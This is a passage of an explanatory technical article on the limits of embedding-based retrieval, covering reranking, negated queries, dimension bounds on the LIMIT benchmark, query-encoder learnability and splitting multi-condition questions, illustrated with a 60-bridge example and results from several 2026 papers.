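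A language model can check the conditions after the search. Degenhart and colleagues gave rerankers all the right documents for each question plus ten wrong ones. GPT-Oss-120B scored an nDCG@5 of 0.970 out of 1 on LIMIT+ and 0.889 on QUEST. MonoT5 scored 0.033 on LIMIT+, which they attribute to a lack of capacity. But with ten wrong documents, a random order would score at least 0.27 on average, so an error in the set-up, such as reversed scores, seems more likely.

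A reranker can't recover documents that the search missed, and a negated question often has very many answers. If only one of the ministry's 60 bridges opened in 1998, 59 bridges answer the negated question, far more than would fit in the ten chunks a system might pass to the language model. Querying a database table of bridges, like those Koshorek and colleagues built, with the condition `WHERE year <> 1998` avoids this problem. As with averages, though, SQL skips any bridge whose opening year is missing.

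### Is the vector too short?

Logical questions can call for almost any combination of documents. The proof in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that vectors of a given length can't serve every combination assumes that each right document must beat each wrong one by a score gap of at least $2\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is called the margin. It has three steps:

1. Every set of $k$ documents needs its own question vector, which scores the members of the set above all the others.
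2. For two different sets, one question vector must prefer some document $i$ to some document $j$, and the other must prefer $j$ to $i$. With the required gap, the two vectors must be at least $2\gamma$ apart.
3. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. For $n$ documents this gives

$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

There are about 75 billion ways to choose ten of the 60 bridges. With a margin of 0.1, the right-hand side is $11^d$, so each vector needs at least 11 numbers. Ordinary embeddings have hundreds, so the proof does not rule them out for the ministry. For sets of 1,000 documents out of a million, the bound rises to 3,296 numbers, more than most embeddings have.

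The large cases look different given a result in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026). If every set of $k$ documents must be retrievable, the largest possible margin is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, however many dimensions the vectors have. For $k=1{,}000$ that is 0.016, so the assumed margin of 0.1 is impossible. Getting close to the largest possible margin takes on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions, which grows only slowly with the collection size $n$. With no margin at all, $2k+1$ dimensions are enough for any collection, but only with unlimited numerical precision.

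The failures on LIMIT must therefore have another main cause. In a version with only 46 people, vectors of 12 numbers can represent all the right answers if a computer adjusts them directly to the test. Yet real embedding models, whose vectors have up to 4,096 numbers, put fewer than 60 per cent of the right answers in the first two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with all 46 descriptions in its prompt, answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

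Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, compared two ways of producing question vectors on 20 datasets, keeping the document vectors fixed. When they calculated each question's vector using the known answers, recall was above 95 per cent on nearly all the datasets. When embedding models produced the vectors from the questions' text, recall rarely reached 50 per cent, even after extra training. On LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned its training questions perfectly but had a recall of 6.8 per cent on new ones, compared with 99.8 per cent for a model with one vector per token.

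The 95 per cent figure relies on hindsight, and a model that sees only the question may never get near it. Wikum and colleagues also prove that learning to get near it from the question alone can be extremely hard. In their artificial task, changing one keyword can change the right results completely, much as "not" does. A small network could solve the task, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance.

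### Splitting a question with many conditions

Suppose that, of the 60 bridges, 20 opened in the 1990s, 15 are steel and 12 charge a toll. If these properties are independent, about one bridge has all three (60 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5). A search for "steel toll bridge opened in the 1990s" has a fairly specific target. Three separate searches would each have 12 to 20 equally good matches, and the right bridge might miss the top ten in all of them. Splitting does help with a question about the Marlow date and the Ostrey cost, because each part has its own target.

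In *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested question splitting on descriptions of books, films, people, medical cases and legal documents, with one to ten conditions per question. They split the longer questions into parts of two or three conditions, searched for each part and added up the scores. For ten-condition questions about books, 16.1 per cent of the parts returned no correct document in the first 50 results, compared with 1.1 per cent of the whole questions.

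The loss was smaller after merging, because one part can find what another misses. Recall@50 on these questions fell from 98.9 to 91.7 per cent with BGE-large, an older embedding model, and only from 100 to 99.8 per cent with Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

In one example, a question with eight conditions described a self-help book by Steve Chandler. One part of the question kept only the conditions that the book be humorous and reassuring, be recommended by peers and offer an action plan. Without the author's name, a general self-help book scored higher (0.650) than the right one (0.576).

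Splitting the question helped at the reranking stage. Yin and colleagues searched with the whole question, then had a reranker score each of the 50 candidates against each part and added the scores. The table gives nDCG@10 (0 to 100) for questions with ten conditions. All the rerankers started from the BGE-large results.

| Stage | Model | Whole question | Split question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | BGE-large | 42.3 | 38.0 |
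| Search | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 45.5 | 44.3 |
| Reranking | Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | 40.2 | 50.8 |
| Reranking | bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 43.9 | 51.7 |
| Reranking | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 51.9 | 66.6 |

A vague part of a question does less harm in reranking than in retrieval, because a reranker doesn't have to find the right book among thousands. Scoring the parts separately also makes it harder for a good match on some conditions to hide a failure on others, but it roughly doubled the reranking time, from 0.45 to 0.98 seconds per question for the largest reranker.

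The gain is less certain outside this benchmark. On three sets of questions about structured records (cameras, employees and software interfaces), reranking by parts beat reranking by the whole question. But on the software interface questions, reranking by parts scored 11.4 and reranking by the whole question scored 10.3, while no reranking scored 19.3.
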